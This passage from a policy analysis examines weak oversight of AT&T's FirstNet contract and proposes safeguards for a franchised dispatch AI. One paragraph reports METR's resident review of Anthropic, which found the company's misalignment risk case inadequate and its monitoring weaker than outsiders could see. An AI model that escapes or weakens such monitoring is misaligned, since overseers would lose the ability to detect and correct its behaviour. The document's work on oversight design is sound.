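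The FirstNet Authority also did little to check whether the network worked. In June 2024 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the Authority had not independently verified AT&T's coverage. The inspector general's *Audit of FirstNet Authority's Oversight of Service Availability* (2026) found that the Authority measured availability at only a fraction of the cell sites and had not checked the Pacific territories. NTIA accepted all four of the audit's recommendations.

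An earlier finding about availability, from the 2023 Maui wildfires, is harder to interpret. *Deadline looms for post-9/11 FirstNet reauthorization* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the inspector general judged FirstNet insufficiently available during the fires. Maui's fire chief, Brad Ventura, has since written that the fire department wasn't using FirstNet devices at the time. It is now adopting them.

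### Who counts as an emergency worker

AT&T earns payments for reaching its connected-device targets and owes up to $3 billion in penalties over twenty years if it misses them. AT&T and a verification company it hires also decide who is eligible to connect. The inspector general's *Audit of FirstNet Authority's Oversight of User Eligibility* (2026) found that AT&T's eligibility policy was broader than the contract, admitting groups such as broadcasting, education and transport organizations that support emergency services. The FirstNet Authority did not require a copy of the policy until July 2024, seven years into the contract, and even then could not use it to judge AT&T's performance.

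In one monthly report from AT&T, auditors found about 96,000 records in which the agency's name was missing, wrong or not clearly linked to public safety. One appeared to be a church and another was related to dermatology. If each record is one device, these records cover about 1.6% of the network's nearly 6 million devices. Many of the users may be eligible people whose employers were recorded badly. When the FirstNet Authority asked about 143 users, AT&T said it had properly approved 125 of them but had "bad data" on their agencies' names.

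The FirstNet Authority could hardly check that answer. It had initially chosen to examine the documents for 19 of the 143, and nine of those had none to examine. Its staff had to view documents in meetings that AT&T arranged, where they could not take photographs or, until January 2024, notes. Four such meetings took more than seven months. The auditors asked to attend one in March 2025, but lawyers for AT&T and the FirstNet Authority advised against it. The auditors observed an hour-long session that June, after finishing their fieldwork, and it did not change their conclusions.

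AT&T also kept control of security testing. The auditors wanted to attack the live network, as hackers might, or to see the results of other companies' tests. The inspector general's *Oversight Challenges Due to Shared NPSBN Network Architecture* (2026) reports that they could not reach an agreement with AT&T on either. AT&T has a legitimate reason to be cautious about attacks on the live network, because FirstNet is built on the network that serves its ordinary customers. The danger in showing the auditors existing test results is harder to see.

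### Interference with the audits

Some of the FirstNet Authority's leaders worked against the auditors. Three senior officials complained that their superiors planned to "combat the OIG" by looking for compromising information about the inspector general, according to the inspector general's *Investigation into Allegations That FirstNet Authority Senior Officials Interfered with OIG Audits* (2025). A companion report, *Investigation into Allegations of Whistleblower Retaliation by a Senior FirstNet Authority Official* (2025), concerns an employee whose team had given records to the auditors. Investigators found both obstruction and retaliation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FirstNet Authority Obstructed Audits, Punished Whistleblower, Says Inspector General* (2025).

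The FirstNet Authority answered that it had new leaders and the people involved had left. Richard Carrizzo, who had chaired its board until autumn 2024, said that staff conduct was NTIA's responsibility, not the board's, according to Communications Daily's *Commerce Inspector General Slams FirstNet Conduct Finds Whistleblower Retaliation* (2025). GAO reported in 2022 that board members weren't sure whether the staff answered to them or to NTIA.

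### Capture or weak administration?

The case for capture is incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The original contract fairly represents the public interest, since it promised coverage in every state by set dates. The changes moved away from that promise and towards AT&T's interest. AT&T also took part, by proposing easier targets and resisting the auditors' access. But any company asks for better terms and guards its documents. The published findings contain no evidence that AT&T offered officials jobs or favours, or that it was involved in the plan to discredit the inspector general. In April 2022, AT&T itself reported that a reseller had been letting ineligible users onto the network.

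Weak administration explains much of the record. The FirstNet Authority lost or deleted documents and had no clear rule about which contract changes needed an outside review. The Commerce Department was supposed to review its contracting office every three years but had not done so since 2017. The officials who obstructed audits may have been protecting their own reputations.

Carelessness alone could explain why nearly all of the officials' mistakes favoured AT&T. AT&T has lawyers who contest any mistake that costs it money, while police departments in a state with poor coverage may never learn that a contract change affected them. As a result, only the mistakes in AT&T's favour are likely to go uncorrected.

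Dependence on the vendor seems to have mattered more than corruption or carelessness. The FirstNet Authority believed it couldn't declare a breach without cutting off emergency workers, much as Oakland's officials couldn't see how to replace their cable company. Emails or employment records could still reveal capture. An authority designing a new franchise doesn't need to determine which of the three mattered most, because most of the safeguards protect against all of them.

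### The renewal due in February 2027

The FirstNet Authority's legal mandate expires on February 22, 2027, but AT&T's contract runs until 2042. If Congress doesn't act, no agency automatically takes over supervising the contract. The spectrum licence would also be in doubt, because it lasts for ten years or until the mandate ends, whichever comes first.

In April 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the mandate to September 2037. The bill would remove the word "independent" from the law and require NTIA's approval for most of the FirstNet Authority's actions, with listed exceptions. It would also raise the number of board members with public-safety backgrounds from three to five. As of November 12, the Senate had neither taken up the House bill nor introduced its own. Mollenkamp reports that Senators Deb Fischer and Ted Cruz were working on a Senate bill and talking to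 Senator Maria Cantwell.

| Group | Position |
|---|---|
| AT&T | Welcomes oversight by a board with more continuity and public-safety experience |
| Verizon | Open FirstNet's infrastructure to other companies and hold more competitions for agencies' business |
| T-Mobile | Relying on one company makes a failure more likely |
| Fraternal Order of Police | Renew without changes, and leave decisions to the board |
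| National Sheriffs' Association, Major Cities Chiefs Association | Keep an expiry date so that Congress reviews FirstNet regularly |
| National League of Cities | Supports the House bill |
| International Association of Fire Chiefs | Worked with the House to return some everyday control to the board |

Verizon and T-Mobile want AT&T's business, but the 2024 outage supports their argument against relying on one company. AT&T warned in 2017 that connecting different companies' core networks would create security weaknesses. This warning also serves the company's own interests, but the ground stop of November 2026 shows that it is plausible. Representative Richard Hudson, whose committee handled the House bill, saw no reason to reopen the debate over AT&T's role, but several senators have questioned that role.

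The police have good reason to want emergency workers in charge, since those workers notice first when the network fails. But it has been unclear whether the staff, who handled the contract changes, answer to the board or to NTIA. Giving NTIA more power would at least make it clear who is responsible. However, auditors have faulted NTIA's own documentation of a $42 billion broadband programme (Keith, 2026, *NTIA Failed to Keep Key Records Behind $42B BEAD Allocations, Audit Finds*). A new chain of command also wouldn't give auditors access to documents that AT&T holds.

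### Safeguards for a new franchise

An authority should separate the people who buy the service from the people who check it. The buyers chose the vendor and will look foolish if the service fails, so unlike an auditor who reports to the legislature, they have their own reasons to overlook a missed target. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) gives another reason, which is that the vendor has to win over both overseers if each holds part of the information.

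The franchise should give the auditor the right to see the vendor's records within days and to test the live system. These rights should also cover the vendor's cloud company and, as far as possible, its AI developer. The authority has to insist on this before it signs, because afterwards the vendor has little reason to agree. The inspector general was still negotiating with AT&T nine years into the company's contract.

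The auditor should also estimate the value of any change that eases the vendor's duties, and publish the estimate before the change takes effect. Suppose the vendor in the illustrative region asks to raise the permitted rate of wrong addresses from 0.10% to 0.11%. This small increase would allow 200 more errors a year. At the earlier figure of $50,000 each, they would cause $10m of harm a year, as much as the whole service costs. The authority might still agree if the vendor offered something of equal value.

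Auditors should choose the records they check at random. The FirstNet Authority picked its 143 users because they looked questionable, so the results are weak evidence about other users. If it had drawn 143 device records at random and found no ineligible users, the true share could still plausibly have been as high as 2.1%, or about 125,000 devices. Finding none in a random sample of 3,000 would have lowered that limit to 0.1%, or about 6,000 devices. The vendor should have to produce documents for every record the auditor draws, and a missing document should count as a failure.

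In dispatch, the auditor can hold the secret test calls and run the call that checks the system every minute. With four staff at $200,000 each and $400,000 a year for tests, the auditor would cost the region $1.2m a year, or 12% of the cost of the service. That is a lot for a small region, but several regions could share one auditor as long as each kept its own test calls.

The authority should publish each centre's error rates, delays and outages every month, along with every contract change and penalty. At the FirstNet Authority's request, the public versions of the FirstNet audits black out many payments and connection targets, and even the names of states that fell behind, so a police chief in one of those states can't use the audit to demand better coverage. Some secrecy is necessary, since a list of security weaknesses would help attackers. But the vendor should have to justify each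 deletion to the auditor, and past payments and missed targets should rarely be withheld.

The auditor's budget shouldn't depend on the vendor's revenue or goodwill. Many regulators collect fees from the companies they oversee, and this can work if a legislature fixes the amount and the company can't withhold it. Independence is at greater risk when the overseer's income rises with the vendor's sales, or when a dispute with the vendor could delay a payment. At the start of the contract, the region could set aside the auditor's $1.2m a year for the whole term. The auditor's mandate should also run at least a year beyond the contract, so that the vendor doesn't outlast its overseer, as AT&T might outlast its own.

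Resident inspectors can see problems that never reach a monthly report. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

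Five days later, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but it found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. The review is an encouraging sign that evaluators with inside information can stay critical, though it is too early to judge the resident arrangement. Anthropic agreed to the access voluntarily, but a franchise can require it.

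Bank supervision also shows how resident inspectors can be captured. After the financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked finance professor David Beim to study how it supervised banks. His 2009 report found examiners too deferential, and one supervisor described seeing capture set in within three weeks. Inspectors who eat lunch with the vendor's engineers every day will start to see things their way. The authority should therefore rotate inspectors every two years or so and have someone who has never worked at the vendor's office review their findings.

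The authority can also bar staff who test the service or negotiate its price from working for the vendor for two years after they leave. A longer ban would make it harder to recruit people who know AI, unless the authority paid them more. The authority should let employees of the buyer and the vendor report problems directly to the auditor, and protect them when they do. The obstruction at the FirstNet Authority was discovered because its senior officials complained.

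### Several vendors, and public operators

Having several vendors helps, because a losing bidder has a reason to expose favouritism, but it doesn't prevent capture. Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force procurement official, negotiated with Boeing over a lease of refuelling aircraft while arranging a job there. Druyun admitted to favouring Boeing in several deals, including some that other companies had competed for, and was sentenced to nine months in prison in October 2004. Rival vendors can also want the same thing from the government. The four companies on the Pentagon's cloud contract compete for orders, but all gain if the Pentagon moves more work to the cloud.

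Managers of a public operator may want to hide bad results even though it has no shareholders. In 2014 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs examined a government hospital in Phoenix whose managers' bonuses depended partly on short waiting times. The hospital had reported that a sample of patients waited an average of 24 days for a first appointment. The inspector general found that they had waited an average of 115 days, and that about 1,700 veterans were missing from the official waiting list. A region that runs its own dispatch AI needs an outside auditor with its own test calls as much as a region that buys the service does.
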